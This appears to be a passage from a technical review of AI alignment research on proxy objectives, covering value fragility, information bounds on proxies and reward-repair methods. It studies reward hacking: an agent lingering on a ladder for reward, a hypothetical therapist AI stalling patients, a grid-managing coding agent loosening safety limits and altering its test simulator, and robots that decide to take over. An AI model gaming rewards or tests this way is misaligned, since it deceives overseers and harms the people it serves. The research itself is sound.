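- *Minimal Balance:* in every state that maximises U, at least one omitted attribute is above its lowest level.
- *Actual Balance:* some omitted attribute is above its lowest level now, and every affordable state in which it is at its lowest is worse than the present one.

Maximising V drives every omitted attribute to its lowest level, so Minimal Balance implies that the agent never ends at the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it ends at a state worse than the start. In the example with well-being limited to 0 or above, Minimal Balance holds because the best state has a well-being of 2. No state with a well-being of 0 is worth more than 0.94, so Actual Balance holds if the system starts at a state worth 1.38 but fails if it starts at one worth 0.88.

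A weaker form of the claim that incomplete proxies cause harm therefore still holds. The harm may be limited, and whether the outcome is worse than the present depends on where the agent starts. The new conditions also assume less about U. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states compare with the present one. By contrast, rescaling U can make Compactness fail even if the order of states stays the same.

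Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once we know that the agent will drive well-being to its minimum, saying that every such state is worse than today is nearly the same as saying that the agent will do harm. But it turns a topological condition into a question people can discuss for a particular attribute. In Neth's example of a university department that maximises its publication count, the question is whether any number of papers could make up for all of them being as insignificant as possible.

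Neth also notes that the argument about omitted attributes works even if U doesn't rise with the attributes in V. Suppose people care only about x, but V measures only y because the two usually go together. If x and y compete for resources, maximising y drives x to its minimum, whatever their correlation was beforehand.

These results all describe the end of optimisation. They don't show how soon the harm begins, which depends on the route the agent takes.

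### Treating means as ends

A proxy can include everything that matters and still assign some of it the wrong role. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. In the second case, health is a *terminal goal*, wanted for its own sake, and eating vegetables is an *instrumental goal*, a means to it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that an agent can do very badly if its reward confuses the two kinds of goal.

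Their example is a Markov decision process with three states:

- In the *common state*, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with probability ε at each step.
- In the *instrumental state*, the reward is −1. The agent can stay or move on to the goal.
- In the *goal state*, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

The measure of success is the average reward per step. Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always tries to move on reaches the goal once every 102 steps on average, for an average reward of 99/102, or 0.97. The worst policy goes to the instrumental state and stays there, earning −1 per step.

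If the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental state a reward of 5, staying there earns 5 per step on the proxy. Carrying on to the goal, which is worth 100, earns only (5 + 100)/102, or about 1.03 per step, because each visit to the goal sends the agent back for a long wait. The agent therefore stays, which is the worst policy for the true reward. Any proxy reward above 0.99 for the instrumental state has the same effect.

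An error of this kind arises if the proxy mixes reward with *value*, which measures how much future reward to expect from a state under the best policy. Up to a change of scale and an added constant, Marklund and colleagues write the proxy as

$$R_V = (1-\beta)\,R_U + \beta\,V_*,$$

where $V_*$ is the value of a state and β is the *degree of conflation*. With the common state at zero, the goal has a value of 99.0. The instrumental state has a value of 97.1 because the goal is only one step away. A β of just over 2% is therefore enough to make the worst policy optimal for the proxy.

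Marklund and colleagues prove that however small β is, the same thing happens if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof uses M > 9/β² and ε < β/3, which is much stricter than necessary. For β = 0.03, it requires M > 10,000, although M = 100 is enough when ε = 0.01.

Such a mixture is "slight" compared with the range of individual rewards, but not with the range of average rewards the agent can achieve. At β = 0.03, the proxy's largest error is about 2.9, in a task where rewards range from −1 to 100. But the agent can reach the goal only rarely, so its average reward can range only from −1 to 0.97, a span smaller than the error. The 2ε bound on regret, where ε is the largest error, still holds, but it allows a regret of 5.9 when the largest possible regret is 1.97.

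Mixing value into the reward keeps rewarding the agent for as long as it stays in a high-value state and, unlike potential shaping, doesn't subtract anything later.

People's choices can produce this mixture even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a person compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour and considers both what happens in each clip and what is likely to follow. The standard way of learning rewards assumes that only the rewards inside the clips matter. If both clips in each pair show a single step from the same state, the starting state's reward cancels out, and the person's choice depends on the difference in value between the two states reached. The learning method treats this difference in value as a difference in reward.

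Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward is exactly the value function plus a constant, so β = 1. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this reward leads to the worst policy for any M above about 1.01. More data doesn't fix the problem. Testing the reward on new comparisons of the same kind doesn't expose it either, because the reward predicts the person's choices as well as any model can. Longer clips reveal more of the true reward, but the method still learns a mixture of the true reward and the value function.

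The theorem covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect learned rewards in practice will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. They argue the danger is greatest when an agent can only rarely reach highly rewarded states but can easily return to states that are close to success and unrewarding in themselves.

A 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues provides some evidence from video games. An agent with a learned reward played *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which it has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and any further reward. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A proxy learned from therapy transcripts might reward getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, an early step in treatment. A cured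 patient leaves, so the therapist could collect more proxy reward by repeating the early step forever.

### Are nearly right values nearly good enough?

Long before the theorems about omissions like these, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something with a detailed and reliable version of human values shapes it. One example is a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which finds the best experience and repeats it until the end of time. Another values the feeling of discovery but doesn't care whether it discovers anything. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky thinks more than one omission would be this bad, though not every one.

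Yudkowsky also argues that nothing would restore a lost value. Most agents would explore only as far as it served their goals, then repeat the best option they had found. A desire for novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of human evolution, so an agent without it would see no error to correct.

This argument needs a different U from the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, where harm is unlimited because each attribute can become disastrously low. In Yudkowsky's cases the future is empty, not disastrous. A natural way to model this is to multiply attributes instead of adding them, so that a zero in one makes the total zero. If U = xy, with x + y ≤ 4 and neither below zero, the best state is worth 4, and maximising x alone gives 0. Actual Balance then holds for any start with some of both. The argument also assumes that a strong optimiser keeps the same V forever. (Formal work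 from 2026 asks how much V must specify about U when the agent is very capable.)

"Slightly wrong" is ambiguous. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that putting a minus sign in front of a utility function changes its description by about one bit, but maximising the result leads to the worst possible outcome. But if values behave like a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, small changes usually have small effects. Suppose the true utility U is −(p − 3)² and the proxy V is −(p − 3.1)², where p is any number. An agent that maximises V picks p = 3.1 and loses only 0.01 of U. Yet the difference between U and V grows without limit as p does, so no uniform error limit could show that this proxy is safe.

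Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that very different outcomes can all be adequate. Suppose an AI maximises a weighted mix of two utility functions, one representing a person's preferences and the other their pleasure. Putting 5% of the weight on preferences would lead to a very different future from putting 95% on them, but Armstrong thinks neither would be a disaster. The danger comes at the extremes, where one component has no weight.

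A commenter asked why a 5% weight should not count as close to zero. If preferences alone were the correct utility function, and giving them a 5% weight halved the utility achieved, the loss would be as bad as a 50% risk of existential catastrophe. Armstrong conceded that the argument was imprecise, but replied that human preferences are too underdefined for any weight to be the true one.

The revenue example supports part of each position. Suppose V adds the same two terms as U but gives well-being less weight than revenue:

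| Weight on well-being | Revenue x | Well-being y | True utility U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 3 | 1 | 1.38 |
| 5% | 4.12 | −0.12 | 0.85 |
| 0.1% | 6.98 | −2.98 | −5.9 |
| 0% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Even a 5% weight on well-being prevents disaster, although the result is well below the best available and slightly below the starting point. Armstrong asks whether the outcome avoids disaster, while the commenter asks how much of the best outcome is lost. Armstrong's view also depends on diminishing returns. If each unit of revenue and well-being were worth a fixed amount, an agent with a 5% weight on well-being would put everything into revenue, as if V had left well-being out.

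In *Risks from Approximate Value Learning*, David Krueger distinguishes dramatic failures, such as an AI that fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces, from relatively benign ones, such as an AI that doesn't understand the pleasure of eating. Krueger's more important benign case is an AI that hasn't learned all human values but accepts correction and handles its uncertainty about them well. Such an AI meets one of the conditions for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of updating the proxy.

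Krueger also imagines a towel-folding robot that behaves well except for a one in 100 million chance each second of deciding to take over the world. It would have about a 73% chance of passing a year of safety tests, but on average it would decide to take over after about three years. With a thousand such robots in use, the first such decision would come after about 28 hours on average. If errors are very rare, independent of one another and catastrophic, as in this example, a small average error over ordinary behaviour offers little reassurance.

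Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, doubts that fragility makes disaster as likely as often supposed. She argues that the standard examples omit a value entirely, like a description of a face that leaves out the nostrils. A model that learned from many examples of human flourishing would probably make milder errors, just as image models draw convincing faces without a written description. A commenter objected that a maximiser would search for bugs in whatever it had learned. This happens in the running example with 1,000 plans. Grace's analogy is more convincing for typical outputs than for the highest-scoring ones.

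Grace also argues that if AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep correcting them, just as laws and social pressure already restrain companies and individuals whose aims differ from everyone else's. Safety then depends on whether correction keeps pace with the systems' growing influence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for an updated proxy similarly requires that the agent not move too far between updates.

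## How much a proxy must say about the true utility when the agent is very capable

People who can correct an agent as it acts can start with a very incomplete proxy. If they have to fix V in advance, it must contain everything the agent will ever need to know about U. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives the minimum amount of information this requires, in bits. The result applies to objectives that score outcomes, not to those that score the actions themselves, such as a reward for imitating people.

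### Counting bits

The *mutual information* between U and V, written I(U; V), is the average number of bits by which learning V reduces uncertainty about U. Suppose U is equally likely to be any of eight functions, and learning V always narrows these to two equally likely ones. Then I(U; V) = log₂ 8 − log₂ 2 = 2 bits.

If the agent builds the proxy V from a k-bit message, V contains at most k bits of information about the true utility U. A person's choice between two replies is a one-bit message, so 100,000 such choices give at most 100,000 bits about U, as long as nobody picked the pairs with U in mind.

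This is an odd notion of closeness, because −U, the worst possible proxy, carries as much information about U as U itself does. A low number of bits can therefore show that V is inadequate, but V may still be unsafe if the number is high.

### Two baselines and a threshold

Marklund and colleagues put true utility, U, on a scale from −1 to 1 and define two baselines. One, the *contemporary value*, is the highest average true utility that a policy can reach if whoever chose it knew nothing about U or the environment. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.

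The *primordial value* is what an expert agent achieves while pursuing an unrelated goal. The agent knows the environment perfectly, but whoever chose its objective had no information about U or the environment. Suppose a superintelligent robot maximises the output of a random network that scores camera images. The resulting world might look nothing like ours. The two baselines resemble B and O in the same researchers' definition of catastrophic performance.

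They consider cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They set a threshold c between the two and call any value below c a catastrophe. In their example, a coding agent manages a power grid and earns reward for keeping outages few and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The contemporary value is that of the grid as people run it now, and a huge blackout could push the value below c.

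The bound also depends on *attainability*. For each outcome, we find the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, then average this over the environments that might be the real one. Let a be the largest of these averages. If a is one in a million, each particular outcome is almost always out of reach.

### The lower bound

Let b be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true utility in that case. If the agent's expected true utility is at least c, then

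$$I(U;V) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{a}\left(c\,\log_2\frac{c}{b} + (1-c)\,\log_2\frac{1-c}{1-b}\right).$$

The bracket is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability c and one that lands heads with probability b. With c = 0.5 and b = 0.001, it is 3.98 bits. If a is one in a million, V must carry about 4 million bits.

Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a toy case in which every outcome is either safe (U = 1) or unsafe (U = 0). Suppose there are a million menus, each with an endless list of dishes, of which one in 1,000 is edible. The designer knows which dishes are edible but not which menu the agent will get, so the designer has to write a V that covers every menu. A menu is then picked at random, and the agent orders the dish on it with the highest V.

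Pointing out an edible dish on one menu takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. To succeed half the time, the designer could do this for half of the million menus and leave the rest to chance, which would take about 5 million bits. A more efficient code saves roughly one bit for each of the million menus, because the designer is free to choose which menus to get right. This brings the total to about 4 million bits, and no code can do better. The bits add up across menus because information about one menu doesn't help with another.

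An agent that knew nothing would do much better here than one that optimised an arbitrary V. In the toy case, most outcomes are unsafe but most policies lead to safe ones, so an agent that wasn't aiming for a particular outcome would usually reach a safe one.

In the toy case, b is the share of edible dishes. The general theorem is weaker because it adds half a standard deviation to b to allow for negative utilities. For the menus, it would give b = 0.017 and require only 2 million bits.

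| Threshold c | Lower baseline term b | Attainability a | Bits needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 4.0 million |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 8.5 million |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 9.0 million |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a billion | 4.0 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 40 |

How much information a proxy must carry about the true utility depends mostly on how attainable outcomes are. Making outcomes 1,000 times less attainable multiplies the requirement by 1,000, while making safe outcomes 1,000 times rarer only roughly doubles it.

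Collecting four million bits would take at least four million human choices, but it is only half a megabyte of data, about as much as a long book. Language models learn from far more text, and some of it describes what people want.

The researchers' estimate for a coding agent is far higher. They suggest that specifying one outcome, a full record of everything the agent will observe, might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But if one record in 1,000 were safe, specifying a safe one would take 10 bits, however long the records were. It would take terabytes only if safe records were almost unimaginably rare. They may be that rare among all possible strings of data, but most of those strings are gibberish that no environment would produce. These estimates therefore don't support the claim that the results apply to "any objective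 produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines".

The theorem is also about averages over possible true utilities and environments, so a proxy with too few bits could still turn out well in a particular case.

### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the true utilities of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one outcome is good then tells you nothing about any other, even one that differs only by a timestamp in a log file, so V has to work like a lookup table, with a separate entry for each outcome.

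Marklund and colleagues relax this in a second theorem, which divides the outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true utility, and the utilities of different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, but *a* now measures how reliably an agent can reach *some* outcome in a cell. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes are attainable in much the same circumstances. For example, a storm that rules out one record of a quiet night on the power grid rules out all the others too.

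That argument is weaker for outcomes that are equally good but otherwise unalike. Suppose each outcome in a cell is attainable one time in a million, independently of the others:

| Outcomes per cell | Chance that at least one is attainable | Bits needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 4.0 million |
| 10,000 | 1% | 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 6.3 |

People can live good lives in many circumstances, so the lower rows are somewhat realistic. But a cell also has to be uniformly good, and a broad description such as "people are healthy and free" includes some outcomes that are bad for other reasons. The truth is probably between the extremes, which differ by a factor of more than half a million.

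The agent in the theorem is also perfectly informed about the environment and always finds the exact maximum of V, but it never uses what it knows about the world as evidence about U. An agent that did so could reach the contemporary value with no bits from the designer, because it could act as an uninformed policy would. The bound still holds for an agent that uses only V as evidence, replacing each score with its best estimate of U given V.

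The theorem depends on how the agent settles ties. Suppose V gives every outcome the same score and so carries no information. In the toy case, an agent that settled the tie by taking the first policy on its list would get the contemporary value, and the theorem would be false. Marklund and colleagues rule this out by having the agent settle ties according to outcomes, regardless of which policies lead to them. Quantilisers deliberately use the kind of tie-breaking this rule excludes, by letting ordinary behaviour settle the choice among top-scoring plans.

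### A few bits and a little optimisation

Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for agents under limited optimisation pressure, which they call Goldilocks' law. They assume finitely many outcomes and policies. Let $P_0$ spread its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies, and let the agent choose the distribution P that maximises

$$\lambda\,E_P[V] - D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0).$$

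The number λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent stays with $P_0$, and in general it gives each policy π a probability proportional to

$$P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda V(\pi)},$$

where V(π) is the policy's expected score on the proxy. The theorem says that for any positive budget of bits, however small, there are a proxy within the budget and a λ above zero for which expected true utility exceeds the contemporary value. The only further condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

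The proof uses a very faint copy of U buried in noise:

$$V = sU + \text{noise}.$$

The noise at each outcome is an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance 1. A small enough s keeps the total information V gives about true utility below any chosen limit. With 1,000 outcomes, for example, s = 0.037 keeps it below one bit. As λ rises from zero, expected true utility at first grows at a rate of s times the average variance of true utility among the uninformed policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of optimisation must increase it.

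The theorem doesn't specify how large λ should be or how much the agent gains, and with s = 0.037 the gain could be tiny. It shows only that some suitable proxy exists. Noise independent of U is a convenient choice for the proof, and a real proxy's errors may be more harmful.

The running example's V is not of this kind, but it shows the same pattern. Here the reference distribution takes the place of $P_0$:

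| Pressure λ | Expected proxy utility V | Expected true utility U |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1.4 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.62 |
| 5 | 1.56 | −5.46 |
| 10 | 2.00 | −9.95 |

With an exploit worth −100, no λ above zero would help.

Strictly speaking, a low λ constrains the agent's behaviour, although Marklund and colleagues describe it as a constraint on the agent's capabilities. A very capable agent could satisfy the same formula if its designers managed to build the penalty into what it pursues.

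### Proxies that pass a test and still fail

By the bound above, proxies with too few bits fail on average. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask instead whether a proxy can pass a given test of similarity to U and still be disastrous.

They define an *optimiser* of power k by how it changes a starting distribution over states of the world. At k = 0 it changes nothing. As k increases, the expected value of V never falls, and as k grows without limit, all the probability gathers where V is close to its highest value. The formula from the previous section is one example, with k in place of λ. Another optimiser moves all the probability to a maximum of V as soon as k is above zero.

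A proxy is *η-catastrophic* if expected true utility ends up at or below η as k grows, for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives all states nonzero probability. If η is the lowest possible true utility, the proxy is *catastrophic*. This definition is demanding because a proxy that meets the condition under some optimisers but not others does not qualify.

Cross and colleagues study three settings, each with its own test, or *proxy condition*:

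| World | Proxy condition | When can a catastrophic proxy pass? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finitely many states | V differs from U on at most a fraction β of states | Whenever β allows one wrong state, if U rates no state as perfect |
| Continuous and bounded | V is wrong by more than α with probability below β | Always, however small α and β are |
| Described by attributes | V increases with every attribute that U increases with | Only if the feasible states have an unusual shape |

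**Finitely many states.** Both functions range from 0 to 1 on a shared scale. Suppose an agent controls two railway switches. Letting both trains go straight on is worth 0.9, diverting only the first is worth 0.7, diverting only the second is worth 0.4, and diverting both causes a crash worth 0. A proxy that matches the first three values but assigns 1 to the crash is wrong on a quarter of the states, and optimising it leads to the crash. With 30 switches there are about a billion combinations, so β would have to be below one in a billion to exclude such a proxy, and passing the test would then require V to equal U exactly.

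The test can be looser if U gives some states the top score of 1, because a catastrophic V must then underrate all of those states and also overrate a terrible one. If m states score 1 and U takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass only if β allows m + 1 errors.

In the running example, with U rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the 99 good plans are perfect, so a proxy capped to the same scale would need 100 errors out of 1,000 to be catastrophic. V led to the worst plan with only one error because it could score the exploit above every good plan. With the same single error, a capped proxy can at most score the exploit equal to the good plans. By the definition, such a proxy is not catastrophic, since some optimisers would pick a good plan, but an optimiser that broke the tie the wrong way would still take the exploit.

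In a continuous world, a state is a point with n coordinates between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The true utility U and the proxy V are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. Testers draw states from some probability density and check how often V differs from U by more than α.

No test of this kind is strict enough to rule out a catastrophic proxy. One such proxy, V, starts as U with its highest values lowered and its lowest values raised, each by less than α, so that no good state scores 1. V also has a spike that reaches 1 at a state where U is 0, and a dip to 0 elsewhere that keeps it on the full scale. If the spike and the dip are narrow enough, the testers will hit them with probability below β. As k grows, all the probability concentrates at the tip of the spike, and expected true utility goes to 0.

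If the world has many dimensions, the spike can be fairly wide and still occupy a tiny fraction of the volume. With 100 coordinates, a region half as wide as the world in every direction contains less than one part in 10³⁰ of its volume. Limiting the error to α at *every* state would exclude the spike, and by the 2ε bound the regret would then be at most 2α.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied proxies that leave out some attributes, while Cross and colleagues assume that the proxy V includes them all. The true utility U and the proxy V both rise with every attribute, but they may trade attributes off differently. Maximising V then always leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls.

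Every point on the frontier is the unique best state for some such V. So if the feasible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier has true utility η or less.

In the recommendation system example, revenue is x, well-being is y and the budget is x + y ≤ 4. If neither attribute can fall below 0, the lowest true utility on the frontier is 0.94, so optimising any proxy that increases with both attributes gives at least that much, whatever its weights. If both can fall to −3, the frontier extends to a point with revenue at 7 and well-being at −3, where true utility is −6.01, and some proxy that increases with both attributes is maximised there. The worst feasible state has both attributes at −3 and a true utility of −14, but optimising a proxy that increases with both never leads to it.

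A proxy can be fully catastrophic only if some feasible state neither dominates nor is dominated by any other feasible state. One state dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The top-left and bottom-right corners of a long, thin rhombus that slopes down from left to right meet this condition, but Cross and colleagues consider this kind of shape unnatural. They also consider the opposite case, where the frontier contains no bad trade-offs, unnatural.

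A proxy that includes everything people value therefore gives a useful guarantee if the worst available trade-off is tolerable. Matching the true utility on nearly all states gives no guarantee under unlimited optimisation, unless the proxy matches it on every state or a cap on V leaves enough perfect states to compete with the bad ones.

These results show that catastrophic proxies can pass, but they don't show that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural. Estimating how likely such proxies are would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training can produce. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

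The results also concern the limit as k goes to infinity, so they don't show when the damage begins. Suppose a bad state has a starting probability of q and beats all the others by Δ on V, and the others tie. The exponential optimiser above gives it half the probability when

$$k = \frac{1}{\Delta}\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

For q = 10⁻³⁰ and Δ = 0.05, k must be about 1,400. If q were 10⁻⁶⁰, k would only have to double. Rarity gives more protection against an agent that draws states at random and keeps the best, which would need about 10³⁰ draws to find such a state in the first case and 10⁶⁰ in the second.

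### Supplying the missing information later

All of this assumes that the proxy V never changes. The forum post *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* calls this setting one-time alignment, in which developers train a system to resemble human values and then deploy it without adjusting it again. An obvious alternative is to supply information about the true utility U while the agent optimises.

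In the menu example, if the designer learns before the agent orders which menu was picked at random, V only has to cover that menu, and the requirement drops from 4 million bits to 4. Marklund and colleagues suggest three sources for such information: the designer can comment on what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the agent can learn what people want from the world around it. They leave open when this is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

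The repair method PBRR, from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, is a concrete version. It keeps the original proxy and adds a learned correction g:

$$R_{V,t+1} = R_V + g_t.$$

In each round, the agent trains on the current proxy, people compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and the program fits a correction g to all the comparisons so far. Two extra terms keep g close to zero on pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. On pairs it ranked wrongly, they keep g close to zero for the better behaviour, so the correction mostly lowers the score of the worse one.

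In the running example, one comparison could be enough. The agent proposes the exploit, the reference policy proposes an ordinary plan, and a person prefers the ordinary plan. PBRR then lowers the exploit's score below the ordinary plan's, and the agent switches to a good plan. If people compared random pairs instead, the exploit would take about 500 comparisons on average to come up. PBRR needs fewer comparisons because the agent finds the proxy's error by optimising it. But somebody has to see the exploit in a simulation or a proposal, because seeing it after the agent has carried it out may be too late.

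The method can also stop too soon. If the agent's new choice beats the reference policy but isn't the best available, people will prefer it to the reference policy. The proxy already ranks it higher too, so nothing prompts a further correction.

One version of PBRR avoids this by exploring. When comparing the usual pair of policies would provide too little information, it considers all the policies that might still be optimal and compares the two whose difference is most uncertain. Its total regret over T rounds is bounded in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 therefore raises the bound on total regret about tenfold and cuts the bound on average regret per round to about a tenth. The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Because the bound applies to total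 regret, it gives little protection if a single bad round does permanent harm.

The researchers checked the bound on three small random tasks with six states, three actions and 729 deterministic policies each. They deliberately built bad proxies, whose optimal policies started at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. Over 50,000 rounds, total regret grew more slowly than √T in the second half, but the test used far more comparisons than there were policies. The theorem's margin for uncertainty was so wide that it would never have ruled out any policy. The researchers had to shrink it, so the check does not confirm the theorem's constants.

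The main experiments used the version without exploration, which the √T bound does not cover. A separate theorem shows that once this version's policy stops changing, that policy does at least as well as the reference policy. The theorem assumes that the preferences are error-free and that every possible pair of behaviours from the two policies is compared.

The experiments used the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments, with simulated rather than human preferences. Each round used between 361 and 6,241 comparisons. PBRR outperformed the reference policy in all four environments, and in every one except traffic it was significantly better than each rival method in at least one round. A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one.

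When PBRR started from a random reward function in the tomato world, it failed to reach near-optimal performance, so the original proxy has to contain some information about U. Doubling the noise in people's choices also made the results worse.

The glucose task is the most relevant to very capable agents. When the researchers trained new policies on the repaired proxy for much longer than during the repair, true return eventually fell. The comparisons had corrected the errors that appeared during the repair's shorter training, and further optimisation probably exposed others. The researchers recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair.
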